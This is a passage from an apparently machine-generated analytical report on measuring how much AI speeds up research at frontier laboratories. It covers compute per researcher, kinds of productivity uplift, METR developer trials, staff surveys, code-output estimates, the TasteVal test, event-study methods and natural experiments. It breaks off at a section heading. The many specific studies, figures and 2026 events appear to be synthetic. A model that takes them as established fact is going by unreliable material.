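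If a limit on automated research took away a laboratory's AI assistance, the effect on progress would change over time. In the example with a full compute response, the laboratory would at first keep its extra experiment compute, and overall progress would fall from 2 times its former pace to 1.3 times. Researchers working by hand could not make good use of so many chips, so the laboratory would gradually move the chips to other uses. Progress would then fall towards its former pace, unless the chips went into larger training runs. The total effect is the right guide to this long-run outcome, but it would overstate how much the limit slows progress in the first few months.

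### Experiment compute per researcher

Monthly figures for experiment compute per researcher would be the best evidence of how much more compute a laboratory used because of AI assistance. Dividing by the number of researchers removes the growth that comes from hiring. The figures should exclude the chips that run coding agents, since those chips supply AI labour and counting them would overstate the increase.

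If research is running 2.5 times as fast as it otherwise would, experiment compute per researcher at 2.5 times its earlier trend would support Tadepalli's split. If compute per researcher were 1.5 times its trend or less, the formula would put uplift at 3.8 or more, and METR's 80 per cent could be a direct effect. Values in between would mean a partial response.

Annual totals would be too coarse to show whether compute use rose before or after AI assistance spread. If experiment compute per researcher rose above its trend before coding agents spread, funding or a new training method probably caused the rise. If it rose only in the months after staff gained access to better agents, AI assistance is more likely to have led the laboratory to use more compute, especially if the same pattern appeared after several models. The staff records that Chan and colleagues want companies to keep would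 provide another check, since researchers who are short of chips should spend more of their time waiting for results.

Anthropic has published its compute allocation for only a single week, which cannot show any of this. The most useful series would begin in early 2025, when Claude led almost none of the company's research. Anthropic could publish it as an index, with the first month set to 100, to show how experiment compute per researcher changed without disclosing how many chips the company has.

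## Direct measures of how much AI speeds up researchers

Most of the estimates so far infer researcher uplift from the acceleration that compute and hiring don't explain. Measuring uplift directly would avoid this inference. Combined with the pace of research, a direct measurement would also show how much experiment compute had grown. Researchers have tried timed trials, staff surveys, counts of code and tests of research judgement. The results range from a slowdown to a 12-fold speed-up, partly because these methods measure different quantities.

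### Four kinds of uplift

In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt distinguishes four quantities that people call productivity uplift. Serial uplift is the researcher uplift in the formulas above. Parallel uplift is the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff to achieve as much without AI. Speed on current tasks is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The fourth is the share of the work that AI does, such as the share of lines of code it writes.

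These can differ widely for the same person. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half planning, reading and talking to colleagues. An agent now writes 95 per cent of her code and makes coding ten times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. If she still splits her week evenly, she produces ten times as much code and the same amount of other work. The table is based on two assumptions: code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, and doubling a team raises its output by only 62 per cent because some of the work overlaps.

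| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Assumed | 95% |
| Speed on this week's tasks | (200 + 20) hours by hand ÷ 40 | 5.5 |
| Parallel uplift | 3.2^(1/0.7) | 5.2 |
| Serial uplift | 10^0.5 | 3.2 |
| Speed on the tasks of a week before AI | 40 ÷ (2 + 20) | 1.8 |

The two speed figures differ because they are based on different tasks. Her old week contained 20 hours of coding, which the agent cuts to 2. This week contains code that would have taken 200 hours by hand, most of which she would never have written without the agent. The extra code is worth something, but less than 180 hours of her time, so the serial uplift lies between the two figures. If someone concluded from the 95 per cent that people now do a twentieth of the work, they would get an uplift of 20.

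Hours worked by agents are just as easy to misread. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Adding the two would make the company's labour seven times as large, but an agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's, and someone has to check the results. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

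### Randomised trials with developers

People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, so METR timed tasks done with and without it. In its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it.

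That slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who had little practice with them. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed may have lasted longer than the slowdown. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI (confidence interval) | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
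| Early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR considers the data unreliable for a more basic reason, which is that between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

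Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10 per cent on seven of them and by 80 per cent on the other three. All ten would take 100 hours without AI and 69 with it, a saving of 31 per cent. If she leaves the three tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is 10 per cent.

The trial also missed people who refused to do half their work without AI for the pay METR offered. METR had cut that pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to refuse. Some of those who did take part were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the speed-up and are very weak evidence of how large it is.

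This kind of bias grows as the tools improve, because developers have more reason to withhold tasks. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign AI to people instead of tasks, so that each developer uses it for all of their tasks or none. That would reduce the incentive to withhold tasks, but AI enthusiasts would be even less willing to join, and the comparison would be less precise.

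Neither trial studied AI researchers. Maintaining open-source software involves much of the same coding as AI research, but far less waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next.

### What staff report

The best-known survey figure is Anthropic's uplift of about 4 for Mythos Preview, from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in the company's research teams. Anthropic asked how much output they produced with the model, compared with having no AI at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Restricting the question to those projects was a sensible attempt to exclude work that staff took on only because AI had made it easy. But Anthropic believes the true uplift was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered this distinction.

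METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have in mind the tasks they do now. If so, their answers can be converted to serial uplift as in the earlier example of the researcher. Her coding has to go 7 times as fast for this week's tasks to go 4 times as fast, so her serial uplift is the square root of 7, or about 2.6. Greenblatt guessed lower, at 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

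The difference matters for forecasts. Greenblatt expected AI to be able to automate coding in about four years, but would have shortened this to 1.3 years if convinced that serial uplift had reached 4x. Greenblatt therefore wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long respondents spent answering it, and to survey staff who understood the different kinds of uplift, even if that made the sample less representative.

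The 12-fold speed-up in the informal polls of October 2026 is much easier to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress if staff were thinking of their current tasks. In the same example, coding would be 23 times as fast and the serial uplift would be 4.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, that uplift would make overall progress about 1.9 times as fast. This reading also assumes that coding took half their time before AI.

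In its smaller surveys, Anthropic asked whether a model could replace a person, not how much it helps one. Of 18 people who answered about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model, which makes the answers a poor basis for a safety decision.

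METR had similar doubts about the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that outsiders could not judge the answers for themselves because Anthropic published only a summary.

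Between February and April 2026, METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. It asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and also asked about the value of their work, with questions such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answers implied that AI increased speed by a factor of 3 and value by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The gain in value can be smaller than the gain in speed because a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour may save two days of work on something she barely needed.

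On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found a slowdown. This casts some doubt on the 2025 figure, although the trial studied different people.

METR found other reasons to doubt the estimates. It had asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. This question measures parallel uplift, so the answers should have been larger than those to the question about months, but they were not clearly larger. Respondents may not distinguish between the kinds of uplift even when asked about them separately. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two measures of value. METR could find public work by only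 two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

In that trial, people overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If the same were true in 2026, the median value of 2 would fall to 1.4 and Anthropic's 4 to 2.8. Nobody knows whether the bias has stayed the same, and practice with the tools may have reduced it. METR recommends that laboratories ask managers or productivity researchers instead, since they may judge an employee's output more objectively.

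### An estimate from code output

Anthropic also counts the lines of code that each contributor merges per day. This number was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and reached eight times its old level in the second quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

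In July 2026 Kwa worked out what it would imply for researcher uplift. The simplest version uses the same Cobb-Douglas function as the earlier example:

uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers produce eight times as much code and spend half their time on coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work.

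The answer could depend heavily on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning and analysis, so Kwa repeated the calculation with different elasticities of substitution. These describe the trade-off between coding and other work within a researcher's job, not the one between labour and compute.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
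|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without more planning, researchers will respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. They can then produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding has become enormously more productive, which frees a lot of time for planning. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. Producing eight times as much code then requires only about four times as much code per hour, so the benefit is again modest.

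The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. For elasticities close to 1, the two effects cancel exactly when code output has grown by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If output reached 20 times its old level, the implied uplift would be 4.5 with an elasticity of 1 and 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5. Kwa's method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

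The table also helps rule out strong complementarity. At an elasticity of 0.3, Anthropic's staff would be spending less than 4 per cent of their time on code and writing it more than a hundred times as fast, which Kwa finds implausible. If the two kinds of work were perfect complements, code output could have at most doubled.

The uplift estimate depends much more on how researchers spent their time before AI. If coding took 30 per cent of it, eight times as much code implies an uplift of 1.9, and if it took 70 per cent, the uplift is 4.3. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. Old calendars and work records at Anthropic could probably provide a better estimate of that share.

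AI may also help less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code. Kwa modelled a case in which each made up half of coding time before AI. With AI, low-stakes code became about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, which gave an uplift of 2.5. Across the splits Kwa considered plausible, the uplift was between 2.3 and 2.7.

### Verbose and low-value code

These estimates treat a new line of code as equivalent to an old one. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.2 to 2.6) for tasks on which they could use AI. If the same applied at Anthropic, eight times as many lines would be equivalent to 4.4 times as many old ones. The next table uses the simple formula to apply this correction to the three quarters for which Kwa gives figures.

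| Quarter | Code per contributor relative to 2021–2024 | Uplift if every line counts | Uplift if AI makes code 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Correcting for verbosity alone brings the latest figure close to 2. Verbosity explains much less of the rise, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025 and Kwa heard that the newer models were not much wordier than the older ones. Uplift grows by about 80 per cent in two quarters in both columns. An uplift of 1.6 or less at the end of 2025 would have made overall progress at most about 1.2 times as fast, which agrees with METR's judgement that causes other than AI had a large influence at the time.

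Low-value code is harder to correct for. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge said the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. Kwa describes similar cases at METR, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks.

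Such code must have some minimum value if people spend their time sensibly. Someone who chooses to spend an hour on it with a 25-fold speed-up must value the result at least as much as an ordinary hour's work. The result would have taken 25 hours by hand, so code that would have taken one hour by hand is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour's work. However, Kwa concedes that some people may write code with agents because it is fun.

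Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, thought these problems could invalidate the argument. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code as before. The formula then gives an uplift of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Rush agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but objected to relying so heavily on one metric.

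The count also includes people outside research, because Anthropic averages over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, including those who build its products. If their output grew faster than the researchers' output, Kwa's figure is too high for research. But Kwa also leaves out any speedup in work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5. That is a reasonable central figure for mid-2026, although the combination Rush describes is plausible.

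Epoch AI has similar evidence from the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change made by 41 core contributors. By these estimates, 8 per cent of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. If the estimates are right, AI must have helped, because no one can do that much in a day unaided. But this measures speed on current tasks, and Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved.

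### AI that designs better experiments

Besides speeding up coding, AI could help by choosing better experiments, which would get more out of every chip even if nobody at the laboratory worked any faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results but cannot write code for them. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours in total.

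Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each problem. The experts used the same coding model and had the same limits, but no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline for this measure:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach it

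Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in the same way, and has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress on a problem tends to flatten out. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that finds the same improvement after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, even if it never gets much further.

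Choosing better experiments is hard to assign to either term in a formula that separates labour from compute. Jaffe and Sherburn treat it as a multiplier on experiment compute, because a laboratory with twice the multiplier gets the same results in half the time on the same chips. In Greenblatt's formula, 2.3 times the experiment compute makes research 1.45 times as fast, the same effect as a labour uplift of 2.

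Suppose a laboratory let Opus 5.5 design all its experiments, and the multiplier carried over to its real research. Research would speed up by 45 per cent with no extra chips, and staff might write no more code. An analyst who had measured compute and coding speed perfectly would still find an unexplained gain. An analyst who inferred uplift from the pace of research would attribute the gain to labour, although nobody was working faster. AI caused the gain, so an analyst who divides the credit between labour and compute can't assume that AI contributes only through labour.

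This kind of help probably came too late to start Anthropic's acceleration. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a multiplier of only 0.14 on the four problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn give a figure. Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reached 0.84 on the full set. Models did not match the best experts until about the summer of 2026, and any gains from better experiments would show up in models released some months later. Weaker models may still have helped people who could tell their good suggestions from their bad ones.

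The multiplier may also be lower in real research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, reliable scores, while frontier laboratories run experiments on many chips at once. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. The test also leaves out choosing which problems to work on, a large part of what senior researchers do.

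Anthropic has tested its models' judgement on its own researchers' work. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.5's 51 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The benefit to a laboratory therefore depends on whether its researchers can recognise when the model has the better idea, and neither Anthropic nor Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether they can.

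## Before-and-after studies of coding agent adoption

Software projects log every change to their code, so an analyst can compare output before and after a project or a person started using a coding agent. Because these logs record ordinary work, the comparison doesn't depend on people's impressions, as surveys do, or lose participants who refuse to work without AI, as timed trials do.

### How an event study works

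In an event study, the analyst lines up units, such as projects or teams, by the date each adopted a tool, and plots their average output in the months before and after. Because output can also change for other reasons, the analyst subtracts the change among units that had not yet adopted the tool. Economists call this difference-in-differences. The earlier comparison of two laboratories, only one of which adopted coding agents, used the same calculation.

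The estimate is correct only if, without the tool, adopters' output would have changed by as much as the others' did. This is called the parallel trends assumption. It can't be tested directly, but the plot provides a partial check. If adopters' output was already diverging from the others' before adoption, the assumption is probably false. A flat line before adoption still doesn't rule out another change at the same time, as when a team adopts an agent because it has just started a large project.

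Units usually adopt at different times, which can badly distort estimates from the traditional two-way regression, a model with fixed effects for units and periods. In the following invented example, two teams would each have run 10 experiments every month without the agent. The agent adds 2 experiments in a team's first month of use and 6 in its second.

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
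| A (adopts in month 2) | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| B (adopts in month 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The agent's true effect averages 3.3 experiments a month while the teams are using it, but the two-way fixed effects regression estimates zero. For month 2, the regression compares team A with team B and finds a gain of 2. For month 3, it uses A as the comparison for B, although A already has the agent. B gains 2 experiments that month and A gains 4, so adoption appears to reduce output by 2, which cancels out the gain found for month 2. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) calls this the negative weighting problem, because the regression subtracts some real gains when it averages the effects.

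Estimating a separate effect for each month since adoption would solve the problem in this example, but not in cases where early and late adopters gain at different rates. *{did2s}* (2021), a guide to a statistical software package, simulates such a case, and the trends before adoption appear to diverge in the regression even though the true trends were parallel. Matching, which means choosing similar units for comparison, does not solve the problem either. *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (2026) reports a simulation in which the regression was still off by about 15 per cent after matching.

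Newer estimators never compare adopters with units that already have the tool. The imputation estimator in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) first fits the unit and period effects to observations without the tool. It then predicts what adopters would have produced without the tool and subtracts that prediction from what they actually produced. In the example, it can estimate the effect only for month 2, because by month 3 no team is left without the agent. If a third team never adopted, it could estimate the effect for month 3 as well.

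### What the studies of developers found

The earliest of the large studies, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), examined Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with similar projects that had not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same estimator to study agents that work alone and submit whole pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a colleague reviews before merging. It separated projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from those that had already used an AI editor.

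Two later studies follow individual developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. In the table, a commit is a saved set of code changes, and complexity is a score for how hard the code is to understand.

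| Study | Comparison group | Output after adoption | Code quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Cursor | 1,380 projects that never adopted | Lines added +29% on average; commits +3%, not significant | Automated warnings +30%; complexity +42% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agent as first AI tool (401 projects) | 606 similar projects | Commits +36%; lines added +77% | Warnings +18%; complexity +35% |
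| Agarwal and colleagues, agent after an AI editor (117 projects) | 73 similar projects | Commits +3%; lines added −6%; neither significant | Warnings +19%, not significant; complexity +43% |
| Demirer and colleagues, all three generations | Similarly active developers one year earlier | Commits +180%; software releases +30% | Not measured directly |
| He and colleagues, one company | Colleagues in the same month | Pull requests +12% at adoption, +46% by April 2026 | No rise in the share of changes later reversed |

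After developers adopted Cursor, commits were 55 per cent above normal in the first month and 15 per cent above in the second, then returned to normal. Greater code complexity slowed later work, but He and colleagues calculated that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the whole gain. They think many developers lost interest in the tool. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits that explanation, but developers may also be more likely to edit settings in busy months.

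At the company, output grew with use, from about 1.5 times its old level after three months to 2 times after nine. The employer paid for unlimited use, and the study ran until April 2026, when the models were much better. Either difference could explain why the gains lasted there.

The size of the company's gain depends heavily on the estimator. The simplest regression gives an increase of 42 per cent, averaged over all months of use. Allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month lowers it to 22 per cent, and the imputation estimator gives 14 per cent, which is marginally significant. He and colleagues argue that the lowest figures understate an effect that grows with use, because the methods behind them count the steep rise of early 2026 as a change that affected everyone. They may be right, but the effects of inputs that grow together are hard to separate, even with monthly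 records on hundreds of people.

Coarse measures showed less harm to quality at the company than in open source, but the share of the company's pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reanalysed the open-source projects studied by Agarwal and colleagues and found that quality declined less in those that had written instructions for their agents. These projects were also much more popular, so good engineering habits may explain the difference, rather than the instructions.

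Gains also shrink between writing code and finishing a product. Demirer and colleagues found that when developers adopted agents that work alongside them, lines of code rose by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so the two are strong complements. If AI research works similarly, a large rise in code or even in experiments may produce a much smaller improvement in the finished model.

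Developers without AI have become hard to find, which affected the choice of comparison group in that study. Demirer and colleagues suspected that many apparent non-adopters used AI privately, so they took their comparison data from a year earlier. Anything else that changed between the two years could then look like an effect of the tool. They ran the same analysis on two products that do not use AI and found very small effects, so this bias is probably minor.

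Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies rather than open-source projects. According to a summary on the website Plushcap, organisations merged 39 per cent more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent. LeadDev reports that nearly two-thirds of the first messages to the agent asked it to write code, and that experienced developers were more likely to ask for plans or explanations. Sarkar later worked with Cursor on data from 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that better models increased demand for AI, so it is hard to separate the tool's effect from the model's.

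### When Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their own agents

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published adoption dates for individual research teams, but talks by staff and an OpenAI paper give a rough sequence. Boris Cherny built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a side project. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* describes it spreading from team to team without a plan. Anthropic's chief executive asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). The figures for Claude Code's first week come from FoxxeLabs' *The Accidental Revolution*, a secondary account.

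*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of AI-generated text for OpenAI employees that came from the company's agent, Codex, rather than from ChatGPT. OpenAI separately reported the share of technical staff using Codex.

| Date | Company | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Internal release of Claude Code; 20% of engineers use it on day one, 50% by day five | FoxxeLabs |
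| February 2025 | Anthropic | Public release of Claude Code | Station F |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | First, limited release of Codex | Johnston and colleagues |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | More than 92% of technical staff use Codex | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Codex share above half for engineers, near zero in legal and recruiting | Johnston and colleagues |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Codex share above 90% for the average engineer | Johnston and colleagues |
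| March 2026 | Anthropic | Research staff already use Mythos Preview, which the company announces on April 7 | Anthropic's system card |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Codex share in late-adopting departments rises from 20% to 75% within a month | Johnston and colleagues |

Only the Mythos Preview entry covers early access to a new model, and it gives just the latest possible start date. An event study would need the exact day each team got access.

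### Obstacles inside a laboratory

If half of Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code within five days, the comparison group of engineers who had not yet adopted it nearly disappeared within weeks. An event study could then measure only the first effects, as in month 2 of the invented example. At the software company, such a study would have found the initial 12 per cent gain and missed the much larger one that came later. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters adopted Codex months after its engineers, but their work is too different from research to serve as a comparison.

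The few people who don't adopt the tools are also unusual. OpenAI says that engineers who use Codex merge about 70 per cent more pull requests than those who don't. This is weak evidence that Codex caused the difference, because the most productive people may adopt first. At the software company, early adopters were nearly two standard deviations above their colleagues in productivity before they had the tools.

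Use of coding agents also keeps growing long after people first try them. By June 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was generating more than 50 times as much text with AI as in November 2025, although nearly all technical staff had Codex by December 2025. A study that recorded only the date of first use would miss most of this increase. Measuring the amount of use instead would create another problem, because researchers with more work to do will use the agent more.

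A new agent often arrives with a new model, and sometimes with new chips. A study by He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three model releases at the software company. It also tested a date in August 2025 when no model was released, and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. In a laboratory, chips that reach every team at once would cancel out of the comparison between teams. But if the teams that get the agent first also get chips first, the comparison will count the chips' effect as part of the agent's.

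Staff who know a better model is coming may put off work until it arrives. Suppose a team that usually runs 10 experiments a week postpones 2 a week for four weeks, then runs all 8 in the four weeks after the model arrives. Its output rises from 8 a week to 12, an apparent gain of 50 per cent, even though the model did not make the team more productive. Analysts can reduce this bias by using a baseline from before staff knew about the model and leaving out the weeks just after it arrives.

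The last obstacle is that a study can't measure capability separately for each team, because by the time a model is finished, every team has the agent and has contributed to the model. The study therefore has to use an earlier outcome, such as the number of completed experiments. Converting that number into AI progress again requires a production function like Greenblatt's, whose constants are uncertain.

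### A design that could work

The most promising version would measure how many experiments research teams complete each week. The laboratory would give a new agent to a few teams at a time over about three months, keeping the model and the chip allocation rules the same for everyone. It would take each team's actual start date from logs, and record the team's staff, its experiment compute and how many of its results entered the training recipe. Completed experiments are a better measure than code because agents make it easy to write code that nobody needs. Anthropic found that 8.6 per cent of Claude Code tasks fixed minor annoyances of the kind that staff said they would usually put off.

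In this invented example, team A gets the agent in week 5 and team B in week 9. Compute is in arbitrary units per week.

| Team | Experiments a week, weeks 1–4 | Experiments a week, weeks 5–8 | Compute, weeks 1–4 | Compute, weeks 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 100 | 120 |

A's experiments grew by a factor of 1.8 and B's by 1.2, so the agent's estimated effect on experiments is 1.8/1.2, or 1.5. The same calculation for compute gives 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, which is a direct estimate of the compute response, the quantity missing from the dispute over METR's 80 per cent. If experiments rise in proportion to compute, the extra compute accounts for a factor of 1.25, and the agent's direct effect is 1.5/1.25, or 1.2.

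Two teams are far too few. Suppose a team's four-week total typically varies by 30 per cent for unrelated reasons. With ten teams in each group, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 75 per cent or more. Detecting an effect of 12 per cent would take more than 200 teams in each group. A laboratory could get closer to that number by pooling several rollouts, or by following individual researchers as well as teams. It could also randomise the order in which teams get the agent, which would remove the bias from keen teams going first. According to Fortune (2026), Cherny suggests that customers run a similar comparison through internal "shootouts", in which one team gets Claude Code and another does without.

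Even a large, well-run study would miss gains that spread between teams, just as a comparison of laboratories misses gains that rivals copy. Suppose B ran 2 more experiments a week only because it copied tools that A's agent had written. The agent would then have added 8 experiments a week at A and 2 at B, 10 in total, but the study would measure a gain of only 6 (18 − 12). The compute records don't show whether this happened, because B's compute also rose by 20 per cent. New chips may have caused B's gain, or B may have used more chips because the copied tools let it run more experiments.

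*Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) partly corrects for effects that spread between neighbouring places by estimating them separately for untreated units close to the treated ones. A laboratory could similarly compare teams that share a lot of code with the early adopters to teams that share little. This works only if some teams are isolated enough to gain almost nothing from the early adopters, and a laboratory that combines everyone's best ideas into one model has good reason not to isolate its teams.

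## Natural experiments and instruments

Before-and-after studies of coding agents are hard to interpret because teams choose when to adopt a tool, and their reasons may also affect their output. An instrument avoids this problem. It is an event outside the teams' control, such as a power failure, a new law or a lottery, that changes one input to their work.

### What an instrument must do

Suppose a storm damages one laboratory's data centre. Its experiment compute falls by 20 per cent for three months, and its researchers find 6 per cent fewer improvements than they otherwise would have. The effect of compute is the ratio of the two changes:

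effect of the input = change in outcome due to the instrument ÷ change in input due to the instrument

Here the ratio is 6/20, so losing 1 per cent of experiment compute costs about 0.3 per cent of research output.

This is correct only if the storm's timing was unrelated to how the research was going and the storm affected research only through compute. If the laboratory's coding agents ran in the same data centre, the storm would also have cut off AI assistance, and the ratio would count the effect of both losses as the effect of compute.

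The instrument also has to change the input a lot. Suppose a ban reduces the share of developers using AI by only 2 percentage points, and output is 0.5 per cent lower that month by chance. Dividing 0.5 per cent by 0.02 would produce a spurious estimated effect of 25 per cent.

Recent events offer several candidates, but each has at least one serious weakness.

| Event | Input it changes | Duration | What is known | Main weakness |
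|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT (2023) | AI assistance | Four weeks | No overall effect over four working days; output 6.4% lower over four weeks | Other AI tools stayed available |
| Service outages | AI assistance | Hours | Stock trading fell about 6% during ChatGPT outages | Researchers can postpone work |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 (2026) | AI assistance | 19 days | No estimate | Older models stayed available |
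| Anthropic's limits on Chinese-owned firms | AI assistance | Since September 2025 | Chinese laboratories still reached Claude | Weak effect on use |
| xAI's loss of Claude (2026) | AI assistance | Since January 2026 | A co-founder expected lower productivity | Staff and compute changed too |
| US chip export controls | Compute | Years | Chinese laboratories kept advancing | They also learned from US models |
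| Late chips or data centres | Compute | Weeks to months | No estimate | Laboratories can protect research from the shortage |
| Anthropic's SpaceX contract (2026) | Compute | Since May 2026 | Higher usage limits for customers | Demand determined the timing |
| Departures and hiring raids | Staff | Lasting | No estimate | People leave troubled laboratories and take ideas with them |

### Shocks to AI assistance

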